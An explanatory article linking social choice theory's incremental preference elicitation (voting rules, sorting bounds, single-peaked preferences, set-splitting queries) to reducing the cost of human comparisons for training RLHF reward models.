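# Incremental Preference Elicitation and the Cost of Human Feedback for Reward Models

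## Voting rules, reward models and the question that joins them

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. In incremental elicitation, whoever runs the process chooses each question based on earlier answers, or stops once the answers are enough to make the decision. Researchers in social choice theory (the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision) have worked on such methods for about two decades, mostly because a full ranking of many candidates is a lot to ask of a voter.

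Companies that build AI systems face a problem that looks similar. They pay people to compare texts written by a language model, and use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score texts. Collecting the comparisons takes time and money. The voting methods might make them cheaper. Examining that possibility requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Voters, rankings and voting rules

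A voter is anyone whose preferences count towards the decision, and an alternative is one of the options. A ranking puts all the alternatives in order from best to worst, without ties. Rankings are transitive, so someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. This lets the questioner infer some preferences during elicitation without asking about them. A preference profile lists every voter's ranking, and a voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a group decision, usually a winner.

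The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a profile with 21 voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Under plurality rule, where only first places count, A wins with 8 votes, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last. The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With *m* alternatives, each voter gives *m* − 1 points to the favourite, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. Here that means 2, 1 and 0 points:

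- A: 8 first places, 0 middle places, 16 points
- B: 7 first places, 7 middle places, 21 points
- C: 6 first places, 14 middle places, 26 points

C wins the Borda count with the fewest first places of the three, because almost everyone finds C at least tolerable.

C also wins both of its head-to-head contests, beating A and B by 13 votes to 8 each. An alternative that beats every other by majority vote in this way is a Condorcet winner. Each voter gives an alternative one Borda point for every alternative they rank below it, so its Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across its head-to-head contests (13 + 13 = 26 for C). Whether it is a Condorcet winner depends only on which contests it wins, not on the margins.

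That difference can change the outcome. In a second example from the same encyclopedia entry, with 21 voters and four alternatives, C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival head to head, but it beats B by only 11 votes to 10. Every voter ranks B above D, and B is the Borda winner with a score of 44 to C's 38. Borda and Condorcet started arguing about cases like this in the eighteenth century, and nobody has settled the dispute. There may also be no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

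How much a questioner needs to ask therefore depends on the voting rule. Plurality requires only each voter's top choice, while computing Borda scores directly requires each voter's full ranking.

### How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't write down a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. These systems learn by trial and error over hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Paying a person to score all of it would be prohibitively expensive, so the researchers explicitly aimed from the start to ask as few questions as possible. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds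 long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers and then scored the system's behaviour in the contractors' place. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the experiments with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

With language models the process usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written examples. What happens next goes roughly like this:

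1. Someone supplies a prompt, such as a question or a request.
2. The language model writes two or more responses to it.
3. An annotator, a person whose job is to judge responses, reads them and picks the better one, or ranks them all.
4. The developers train a reward model on many such judgments. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
5. The language model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

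*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), illustrates the third step with a real comparison. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together form one training example for the reward model.

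The language model trained in the last step is called the policy, meaning the thing that chooses what to do. The training objective rewards high scores but subtracts a penalty when the policy moves far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the policy may learn to produce odd texts that the reward model overrates.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used these steps to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method became the standard. About 40 contractors did the labelling. The reward model's prompt set had 33,000 entries. The final step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses. Once trained, a reward model can score any number of new responses for only the cost of computing, so most of the human judgment goes into the comparisons used to train it.

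The usual intuition for asking annotators to compare answers rather than write them, as Lambert puts it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

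RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The introduction to Lambert's RLHF Book describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works in areas like mathematics where a program can check the answer. Human preferences matter most for tasks without such a check.

### From a choice to a score

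An annotator gives a choice and the reward model has to produce a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices depend on hidden scores. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward of response *y* to prompt *x*. The model assumes that an annotator prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

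The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the gap is 0, the annotator is equally likely to choose either response. If the gap is 1, the annotator chooses the higher-reward response with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

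Training runs this backwards. The developers know the choices and look for rewards that would have made those choices likely. For a comparison in which the annotator chose *y*⁺ over *y*⁻, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

and the total loss adds this up, or averages it, over all comparisons. Some values, using natural logarithms:

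| Reward gap in favour of one response | Predicted chance that the annotator picks it | Loss if the annotator does | Loss if the annotator picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each comparison raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The strength of this update is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the two rewards differ by 1, the strength is 0.27 when the annotator picks the response with the higher reward and 0.73 when they pick the other. If the rewards differ by 4, picking the response with the higher reward gives an update of only about 0.02. Two comparisons that take an annotator equally long can therefore change the reward model by very different amounts, so choosing the questions carefully might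 help.

The model's predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of quality. The reward model also calculates its scores rather than storing a separate one for each response. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, a language model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numerical features (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and the reward is a weighted sum of these. The weights are learned from comparisons, so a judgment about two answers on South African politics also shifts the scores of many answers that no annotator has read.

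### The proposal

Voting and reward modeling correspond fairly well in theory. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) matches voters with the people who judge responses and the voting rule with the reward model, though a reward model must also score alternatives that nobody has voted on. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) goes further and surveys a result that ties Bradley-Terry training to the Borda count. In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice should inform who gives feedback, what kind of feedback developers collect and how they combine it.

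Suppose an annotator has eight responses to one prompt. A complete ranking would settle all 28 pairs. If the annotator only divides the eight into a better four and a worse four, every response in the top group beats every response in the bottom group, so one question settles 16 pairs. Dividing each group of four in half settles 8 more. These three questions settle 24 of the 28 pairs, leaving only the order within four groups of two.

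Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026), in *Query-Based Committee Selection*, studied questions of this kind for elections in which voters have limited attention. In their simulations, repeated halving gave the best trade-off between voters' effort, estimated with assumed formulas, and closeness to the committee that full Borda scores would have elected. This leads to the proposal for reward models, which is that annotators might supply as much training signal with less work if a few structured questions recover most of a ranking.

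Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate the labour cost of one human preference label at about 1.30 US dollars, based on a rough average of the bill for one earlier project. A label from an AI judge cost between one and two cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. Using AI labels also saves annotators' effort, and on their helpfulness task, AI-labelled data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tried both. A cheaper way of asking people therefore has to compete with AI labelling as well as with the ordinary method of asking about one pair at a time.

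Where could a saving come from? There are three candidates, and they rest on quite different facts about voters and questions.

Some questions can be skipped because they only compare alternatives that can't win. The rankings of the 21 voters in the first table contain 63 pairwise preferences, three for each voter. But C is established as the Condorcet winner once 11 voters are known to prefer C to A and 11 to prefer C to B. With luck in the order of asking, this takes 22 answers, and no voter has to compare A with B. Regret-based methods turn this into a general stopping rule. They calculate how much worse than the best alternative the current choice could still be, given what remains unknown. In the version that *RIGA* (2023) describes for a single decision maker, questions continue until that worst case is within a chosen tolerance, and a tolerance of zero guarantees the best choice.

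Preferences may also have structure, so that some answers predict others. If each voter prefers the candidates nearest to her own position on a political map, a questioner who knows the map and finds her position knows her whole ranking. Voters may also resemble one another. Zimet and colleagues found that questioning one voter thoroughly before moving on to the next worked better in simulated elections close to unanimity, while spreading the questions across voters worked better when there was a lot of disagreement. A reward model also relies on structure, through the assumption that responses with similar features deserve similar scores.

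An annotator also has to read two responses before she can compare them, and responses can be long. If she judges the six possible pairs among four responses as separate tasks, rereading the responses each time, she reads twelve texts. If she ranks all four together, she reads four, and the developers get the same six pairs. With nine responses, which form 36 pairs, ranking takes nine readings and separate comparisons take 72. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors between four and nine responses at a time to rank. They said they did this to speed up the collection of comparisons.

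## How many questions a complete ranking takes

Because rankings are transitive, a questioner can find an annotator's ranking of nine responses without asking about all 36 pairs. The number of rankings the annotator might have sets a lower bound on how many questions are needed.

### The sorting bound

With *m* alternatives there are *m*! = *m* × (*m* − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings, and at the start the questioner can't rule out any of them. A comparison query, which asks which of two alternatives the voter prefers, has two possible answers. Each answer is consistent with some of the remaining rankings, and one of the two groups holds at least half of them. In the worst case the voter's ranking is always in the larger group, so *q* comparisons can't be relied on to shrink the list by more than a factor of 2^*q*. Getting down to a single ranking therefore requires 2^*q* ≥ *m*!, which means

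$$q \ge \log_2(m!) \approx m\log_2 m - 1.44\,m$$

For large *m* the first term dominates, so people usually quote the bound as "about *m* log *m*". If all rankings are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂(*m*!) bits of information. A question with two answers yields at most one bit, so even the average number of comparisons can't fall below log₂(*m*!).

Conitzer (2014) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that this is the same problem as sorting a list in computer science. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, comes close to the bound. With eight alternatives, the questioner first compares them in four pairs, which takes 4 questions. She then merges the pairs into two ranked groups of four. To merge two ranked groups, she compares their top alternatives, moves the winner to a new list, and repeats this until one group is empty. Each of these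 two merges takes at most 3 questions, and merging the two groups of four takes at most 7. The total is at most 17 questions, one more than the bound.

| Alternatives | Possible rankings | Comparisons needed, at least | Merge sort, at most | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 525 | 573 | 4,950 |

Merge sort needs far fewer questions than asking about every pair when there are 100 alternatives, but only slightly fewer when there are four. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and in that range merge sort saves at least one question in six for four responses and about two in five for nine.

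### What one answer can reveal

A question with *k* possible answers yields at most log₂ *k* bits, so questions with more possible answers can do more. For eight alternatives:

| Question | Possible answers | Bits, at most | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two is better? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of the eight is best? | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Which four are better than the other four? | 70 | 6.1 | 16 |
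| What is the full ranking? | 40,320 | 15.3 | 28 |

An answer provides the maximum information only when all possible answers are equally likely. If one of the eight responses is obviously the best, asking for the favourite provides almost no information.

The number of pairs an answer settles is a poor measure of how much information it carries. Naming a favourite settles seven pairs but carries only three bits, because all seven follow from one fact. Three questions can split the eight into a top and bottom four, and then each four into a top and bottom two. This settles 86% of the pairs, but the answers carry at most 6.1 + 2.6 + 2.6 = 11.3 bits, or 74% of the information in the ranking. The other 4 bits are the order within the four groups of two.

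A question with 70 possible answers is also harder to answer than one with two. Suppose an annotator has to divide eight responses into a better half and a worse half, and can only judge them by comparing two at a time. Six comparisons have at most 64 outcomes, so she needs at least seven to be sure of dividing the responses correctly. The questioner records all of this work as one query. She may have quicker ways of judging, such as forming a rough impression of each response, but we can't tell from the number of queries whether she does. A bigger question can certainly reduce how often she has to reread the responses.

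### Preferences that follow a line

The bound depends on the number of rankings a voter might have, so a questioner who can rule out some of them in advance needs fewer questions. The best-known way to do this is to assume single-peaked preferences. This means that the alternatives lie on a line, and each voter has a favourite and likes the alternatives on either side of it less the further away they are. For example, if housemates are choosing a thermostat setting, someone whose favourite is 19°C should prefer 20°C to 21°C and 18°C to 17°C, but could rank 18°C and 20°C in either order.

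With eight settings, from 16°C to 23°C, the voter's least favourite must be 16°C or 23°C, because every other setting is either her favourite or lies between her favourite and one of the ends. The same holds for the seven settings left after her least favourite is removed, and so on. Every place in the ranking except the top one therefore has two candidates, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible rankings (7 bits) instead of 40,320 (15.3 bits). For *m* settings, there are 2^(*m*−1) possible rankings. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) describes a method that compares the two ends of the line, puts the loser in the lowest open place, and repeats with the remaining settings. It takes *m* − 1 comparisons, so no method can beat it in the worst case.

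Conitzer's algorithm works from the top instead. Suppose the voter's ranking, unknown to the questioner, is 19, 20, 18, 21, 22, 17, 23, 16.

1. Find the favourite by repeated halving. The questioner compares two neighbours in the middle of the line, 19 and 20. The voter prefers 19, so her favourite is 19 or colder. She prefers 18 to 17, so it is 18 or 19. She prefers 19 to 18, so it is 19.
2. Work outwards. Her second choice must be next to 19, so the questioner compares 18 with 20, and 20 wins. The next candidates are 18 and 21, and 18 wins. Then 21 beats 17, 22 beats 17, 17 beats 23 and 23 beats 16.
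3. Stop when one end of the line has a place in the ranking. Whatever is left lies on one side of the favourite, so its order is already known.

This took nine comparisons, the most the algorithm can need for eight alternatives. Its limit for *m* alternatives is *m* − 2 + ⌈log₂ *m*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 alternatives the limit is 105, against 573 for merge sort. Working from the bottom takes slightly fewer comparisons in the worst case, but Conitzer's algorithm finds the favourite early, which is useful when the group only wants a winner. It can also finish sooner. A voter who ranked the settings 19, 18, 17, 16 and then 20 upwards would have answered only six questions.

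Conitzer proves that no method can use far fewer than *m* questions, such as a number proportional to the square root of *m*. Suppose a voter's favourite is in the middle of the line, and she ranks both settings one step away above both settings two steps away, and so on outwards. Whether she prefers the colder or the warmer setting in one pair has no bearing on which she prefers in another. There are (*m* − 1)/2 such pairs, each holding a separate bit, and one comparison can reveal at most one of those bits.

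### When nobody knows the line

So far the questioner has known the order of the alternatives along the line. If she doesn't, the first voter could have any ranking, because every ranking is single-peaked on some line, so finding that voter's ranking takes a full sort. Conitzer shows that once one complete ranking is known, each later voter has to answer at most 4*m* − 6 comparisons, even though that ranking doesn't reveal the line.

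His example has six alternatives. The first voter ranks them a, d, f, b, c, e, and the questioner must find the second voter's ranking, which is c, e, b, f, a, d. The questioner compares each alternative with the best so far and finds the second voter's favourite, c, in five comparisons. An alternative lies between the two favourites, a and c, exactly when each voter prefers it to the other's favourite. The first voter prefers d, f and b to c, so the questioner asks the second voter to compare each of these with a, and learns that only b and f lie between the favourites. The two voters must rank everything from a to c in opposite orders, so the second voter's order for these four is c, b, f, a, with no further questions needed. Three more comparisons put d at the bottom and e just below c.

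That makes 11 comparisons, and merge sort also needs at most 11 for six alternatives without any information about other voters. Merge sort's worst case is no higher than 4*m* − 6 for up to 25 alternatives. In Conitzer's experiments, the method needed about 3*m* comparisons on average, or 24 for eight alternatives, compared with at most 17 for merge sort. The method is an improvement for long lists, but an annotator ranking between four and nine responses would answer more questions with it than with merge sort.

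People's preferences may not be single-peaked. Conitzer knew of no studies of how often voters' preferences are, and expected the answer to depend on the election, since a candidate's charm or friendship with the voter can matter regardless of left-right position. Elkind and colleagues expect real data to satisfy such conditions exactly only in rare cases. They cite an analysis of Irish election data that found preferences close to single-peaked in two dimensions, and another study in which the datasets close to single-peaked mostly had few alternatives. Conitzer (2007), in the conference version of the same paper, suggests checking by asking the voter to compare each alternative in the finished ranking with the one directly below it, which takes at most *m* − 1 extra comparisons. In the thermostat example she has already compared six of the seven neighbouring pairs, so the check needs only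 one new question, 21 against 22.

*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) studies preferences that are single-peaked on a tree rather than a line. The number of comparisons per voter grows like *m* log ℓ, where ℓ is the number of branch tips. As ℓ increases, the number of comparisons rises from that needed for a line towards that needed for an ordinary sort.

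### Distances, and voters on a line

Knowing the distances between alternatives helps much more than knowing only their order. Suppose each alternative has a known numerical position, the voter has an unknown one, and she ranks the alternatives by how close they are to her. If she prefers A to B, she is on A's side of the midpoint between them. The questioner can therefore halve the list of remaining midpoints with each comparison.

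In Conitzer's example, five alternatives lie on a line at 0.02, 0.42, 0.46, 0.78 and 0.92, and a voter at 0.52 prefers the alternatives closer to her. Three comparisons place her between 0.47 and 0.60, each the midpoint of a pair of alternatives. No other pair's midpoint lies between those two, so her whole ranking is known. In general, 2⌈log₂ *m*⌉ comparisons are enough to rank *m* alternatives, or 14 comparisons for 100 alternatives.

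This depends heavily on knowing the positions in advance. If the questioner knows only that each alternative lies somewhere in its own short interval, then in the worst case eliciting the rankings of *n* voters takes at least *nm*/2 comparisons in total. Learning the rankings of many earlier voters doesn't remove that requirement.

The voters can be put in order instead of the alternatives. Preferences are single-crossing if the voters can be ordered so that, for any two alternatives, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other. Economists apply this to tax rates by ordering voters by income. If someone prefers a higher rate to a lower one, everyone poorer than her should too.

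Dey and Misra (2018) show in *Preference Elicitation For Single Crossing Domain* that this reduces the number of comparisons needed. If the questioner knows the order of the voters and can return to any of them, she can take each pair of alternatives and search for the point in the order where opinion switches. For eight alternatives and 1,000 voters, that takes at most 12 comparisons for each of the 28 pairs, or 336 in total, so most voters would answer no questions. Sorting each voter's preferences separately could take 17,000 comparisons. If voters arrive one at a time and can't be asked again after they leave, the number rises to around *m* comparisons per voter once there are many voters, where *m* is the number of alternatives, because the questioner has to confirm each voter's ranking before that voter leaves.

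In *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025) study a simpler kind of preference, in which each voter approves of every candidate within some interval of a line and no others. With *m* candidates, there are at most *m*² + 1 such ballots, so a ballot holds only about 2 log₂ *m* bits. The questioner may ask whether a voter approves of a particular candidate, or whether all the candidates she approves of lie between two points. If the questioner knows the probability distribution from which voters' intervals are drawn, the expected number of questions per voter is proportional to log *m*. The answers show which candidates a voter approves of, but not how she would rank them.

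### What could take the place of the line in reward modelling

The numerical features from which a reward model calculates its scores give each response a position, even though responses have no obvious order from left to right. If people's preferences follow a weighted sum of those features, an answer about one pair of responses constrains the answers about many others.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study a closely related problem. They place *n* objects at known points in *d*-dimensional space and assume that a person ranks them by distance from an ideal point that the questioner doesn't know. This includes rankings by a weighted sum of the coordinates, since an ideal point very far away in some direction produces the same order as a sum that increases fastest in that direction. They also assume that every answer agrees with the person's true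 ranking.

In two dimensions, each comparison tells the questioner on which side of a line the ideal point lies, where the line runs halfway between the two objects. All the possible lines cut the plane into cells, and each cell corresponds to one ranking. The number of cells grows roughly like *n*^(2*d*), far more slowly than *n*!, so the lower bound on comparisons falls to around 2*d* log₂ *n*. Counting the cells exactly gives the fewest comparisons that could guarantee a complete ranking:

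| What the questioner knows in advance | 8 alternatives | 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 525 |
| Order on a line, single-peaked preferences | 7 | 99 |
| Positions in 1 dimension | 5 | 13 |
| Positions in 2 dimensions | 9 | 24 |
| Positions in 10 dimensions | 16 | about 100 |

Their method gets near the bound by taking the objects in random order and comparing each new one with those already ranked, skipping any comparison whose answer follows from earlier answers and the known positions. After *k* objects, the ideal point is confined to a small cell, and a new comparison is needed only if its dividing line passes through that cell. The probability of this is at most a constant times *d*/*k*². A new object has *k* possible comparisons, so it needs about *d*/*k* questions on average. Summed over all *n* objects, the total is proportional to *d* log *n*. In simulations with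 100 objects and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the number of questions never exceeded twice the lower bound.

This is an average over all possible rankings, treated as equally likely. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the objects can require at least *n* − 1 comparisons.

Choosing pairs at random loses nearly all of the benefit if the aim is an exact ranking, because the batch has to contain the particular comparisons that border the right cell. With 100 objects in ten dimensions, a random batch would need more than 93% of the 4,950 pairs to have an even chance of determining the ranking. A reward model doesn't need an exact ranking, however. Jamieson and Nowak also show that if the questioner correctly ranks a random subset of *k* objects, any complete ranking that fits both the subset and the map gets only a small share of all pairs wrong, on the order of *d*/*k*². The gap between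 chosen and random questions should therefore be narrower for a reward model than for an exact ranking.

The more serious obstacle is the number of dimensions. When *n* is at most *d* + 1, Jamieson and Nowak's count gives all *n*! rankings, so the map rules none out. With LLaMA's 4,096 features and only nine responses to a prompt, each of the 362,880 possible orders will normally match some set of weights. The ordinary sorting bound therefore still applies to an annotator ranking those nine responses. Any saving has to come across prompts, once judgments about thousands of earlier responses have narrowed down the weights enough to make the next judgment predictable.

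The assumptions also fit human judgments only loosely. Jamieson and Nowak used people's ratings of how similar 100 sounds were to test a version of their method that tolerates wrong answers. Even the best two-dimensional map they could fit ordered 23% of the pairs differently from the human ratings, and adding a third dimension only reduced this to 21%. Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent ratings and some from the map's failure to capture what people heard. Reward modelling adds another restriction, since annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, while Jamieson and Nowak's method allows comparisons between any two objects.

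Far fewer dimensions may be enough to describe how people differ. *LoRe* (2025), by Bose and colleagues, presents a method that learns a small set of basic reward functions from many users' comparisons and gives each user a personal set of weights on them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on the same idea, using a few shared directions within the features of an existing reward model. If ten directions were enough, a new user would be described by ten unknown numbers instead of 4,096, and ranking 100 responses for her would take at most about 100 bits instead of 525. She could still rank the nine responses to a single prompt in almost any order. The shared directions also have to be learned first from other people's comparisons, much as Conitzer's first voter has to complete a full sort before later voters can answer fewer questions.

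## Recursive set-splitting queries step by step

A questioner who knows nothing in advance about a voter's preferences can still choose how much to ask in each question and whether to stop before the ranking is complete. Zimet and colleagues study both choices. Their target is the committee of fixed size *k* that full rankings would elect under *k*-Borda, the rule that selects the *k* alternatives with the highest Borda totals. Each question has a cost, and the questioner tries to get as close to that committee as a budget allows.

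### One format for many questions

A refinement query gives the voter a set of alternatives and a list of fractions that add up to 1. She divides the set into groups of those relative sizes and ranks the groups from best to worst, but doesn't rank the alternatives within a group. Her answer is an ordered partition. If the fractions don't give whole numbers, each group's size is rounded up or down.

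For a voter who ranks four alternatives A, B, C, D, the format covers all of these questions:

| Name | Fractions | Question in words | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 1/4, 3/4 | Which is best? | A, then {B, C, D} |
| Last | 3/4, 1/4 | Which is worst? | {A, B, C}, then D |
| Next and last | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Which is best and which is worst? | A, then {B, C}, then D |
| Split | 1/2, 1/2 | Which two are better than the other two? | {A, B}, then {C, D} |
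| Full ranking | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | What is the order of all four? | A, B, C, D |

The simulations use the first four. An ordinary comparison splits a set of two. The questioner always fixes the group sizes, so an annotator who thinks three of four responses are good still has to put one of those three in the lower half.

### Five ways to price a question

A budget for questions requires a cost for each one. Zimet and colleagues propose five cost functions. Below, *m* is the number of alternatives in the question, *g* is the number of groups, and *b* is the fraction of alternatives in the last group.

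| Function | Cost | Idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | *m* | The voter has to consider every alternative |
| (2) | *m*(1 − *b*) | She only picks out the earlier groups, and the last group is whatever remains |
| (3) | *m*(1 − *b*)(*g* − 1) | More groups make the question harder |
| (4) | *m* · *g* · (1 − Var) | More groups and more even groups make it harder |
| (5) | *m* log *g* | Running time, if the voter is a computer program |

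Var in function (4) measures how uneven the groups are. It is the average squared difference between each group's fraction and 1/*g*, so it is zero when all groups are the same size.

The second and third cost functions each fix a problem with the one before. Function (1) assigns the same cost to picking the best of four items as to splitting them into two pairs, although the split looks harder. Function (2) assigns these queries costs of 1 and 2, respectively. But it also assigns a cost of 2 to dividing the four items into a best, a second-best and a remaining pair, which requires more than the even split does. Function (3) raises the cost of this three-way division to 4 and keeps the even split at 2.

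To compare the functions more systematically, Zimet and colleagues set out four axioms, or conditions that a sensible cost function should meet:

- *Empty questions.* A question with only one group or one alternative costs nothing.
- *Prefix monotonicity.* Adding alternatives in new groups at the bottom raises the cost. Dividing six alternatives into groups of 1, 3 and 2 has to cost more than dividing four into groups of 1 and 3.
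- *Multiple monotonicity.* Keeping the fractions and doubling the number of alternatives at least doubles the cost, and likewise for any other multiple.
- *Variance monotonicity.* With the same alternatives and the same number of groups, more even groups cost more.

All five functions meet the first three axioms (the first one by definition), but only function (4) meets the last. Functions (2) and (3) fail it. Under both, naming the best of 100 alternatives costs 1, but naming the worst costs 99, because the 99 others count as the group that the voter picks out. Finding the worst is unlikely to be 99 times as much work as finding the best. Splitting the 100 in half costs 50. Function (5) fails because its cost for a two-group question is the same whatever the sizes of the groups.

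Variance monotonicity requires only that naming the favourite cost less than halving the same set, by any amount. With two groups, Var can't exceed 1/4, so under function (4) naming the favourite always costs at least three quarters as much as halving the set. For 100 alternatives, the costs are 152 and 200. This narrow gap comes from the formula, not from measurements of voters.

### From groups to scores

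The questioner never asks a voter to compare alternatives in different groups, because their order is already known. Each new question splits one existing group. When the budget runs out, every voter has an ordered partition, and each alternative in it must be given a score to compute the Borda count.

Zimet and colleagues give each alternative in a group the average score of the positions the group covers. With four alternatives, positions one to four are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If a voter has only said that A and B are better than C and D, then A and B get 2.5 each and C and D get 0.5 each. A voter who has answered no queries gives every alternative 1.5 and so has no effect on the result. Equivalently, each alternative gets one point for every implied pair it wins and half a point for every pair whose order is unknown.

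Averaging is an established way to score ties, and *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* (2016) compares it with others. In its example, a voter ranks a and b equal first, c and d equal next, and e last. Averaging gives them 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which adds up to 10 points, the same as a full ranking of five. Another rule gives every option in a tied group the lowest score the group covers. The scores are then 3, 3, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 8. Under this rule, voters who had answered fewer questions would give out fewer points, while averaging keeps the total the same for every voter.

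### A run with four alternatives

The questioner also has to decide how to divide the budget among voters. Zimet and colleagues try two ways. One is to question the voters in turn, using about the same share of the budget on each. The other, which they call first come, first served, is to get the first voter's complete ranking before starting on the second.

Their worked example has two voters and a committee of two. The first voter ranks A, B, C, D and the second ranks B, A, C, D. The budget is 24 and prices follow function (4), so splitting four alternatives costs 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 and splitting two costs 4. If the questioner spends equally, the run goes like this:

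1. She asks the first voter to split all four. The answer is {A, B} over {C, D}, and 16 units remain.
2. She asks the second voter the same question and gets the same answer. 8 units remain.
3. She asks the first voter to split {A, B}. The answer is A over B, and 4 units remain.
4. She asks the second voter to split {A, B}. The answer is B over A, and the budget is gone.

Each voter gives 3 points to one of A and B, 2 to the other, and 0.5 each to C and D. A and B total 5 points each, and C and D total 1 each, so A and B form the committee, as they would with full rankings.

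First come, first served selects the same committee. The first voter's complete ranking takes three splits and 16 units, leaving 8 for one split by the second voter. The totals are then 5.5 for A, 4.5 for B, 1.5 for C and 0.5 for D.

In the equal-spending run, the last two questions achieved nothing, because after step 2 A and B were each certain of at least 4 points, while C and D could reach at most 2. A questioner who checked for this would have stopped with a third of the budget unused. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) builds this kind of check into single-winner elections. Zimet and colleagues describe their rules as rudimentary and non-adaptive. The answers determine which groups exist but never change the type of question or how the budget is divided.

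### The simulated elections

Combining four question types with two ways of allocating questions gives eight strategies. Zimet and colleagues tested them on 5,000 simulated elections from each of two models, with 100 voters, 100 alternatives and a committee of 50. They scored each strategy by how many members of its committee would have to be replaced to match the *k*-Borda committee. A randomly chosen committee would have 25 wrong members on average.

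In the first model, impartial culture, each voter's ranking is drawn at random from all possible rankings, and prices follow function (4). In the second, every voter and alternative is a random point in a square, each voter ranks the alternatives by distance, and prices follow function (5). In both models, splitting almost always gave the best accuracy for its cost. How the questioner divided the budget mattered much less, though spending equally did slightly better.

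Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, give some reason for caution about this setup. They surveyed 163 papers and found that more than half of those with rankings used impartial culture, which they call "highly unrealistic". They accept it as a common yardstick but urge researchers to add other models. They also note that elections with 100 to 500 voters and as many alternatives are typical of committee-voting experiments but not particularly realistic.

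A third experiment answers part of this. Zimet and colleagues generated elections from a wider range of models and arranged them on a map by similarity. The models included the Mallows model, in which voters' rankings scatter around a shared central ranking, and an urn model, in which each ranking drawn becomes more likely to be drawn again. Splitting was the best strategy for most of these elections, again with (4) as the cost function.

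Four extreme elections serve as landmarks on the map. In "identity", all voters have the same ranking, so one voter's full ranking is enough to elect the right committee. In "stratification", all voters agree which half of the alternatives is better but not on the order within each half. If the committee is also half the alternatives, one voter can identify it with a single split. In "uniformity", every ranking is equally common. In "antagonism", half the voters have the opposite ranking to the other half.

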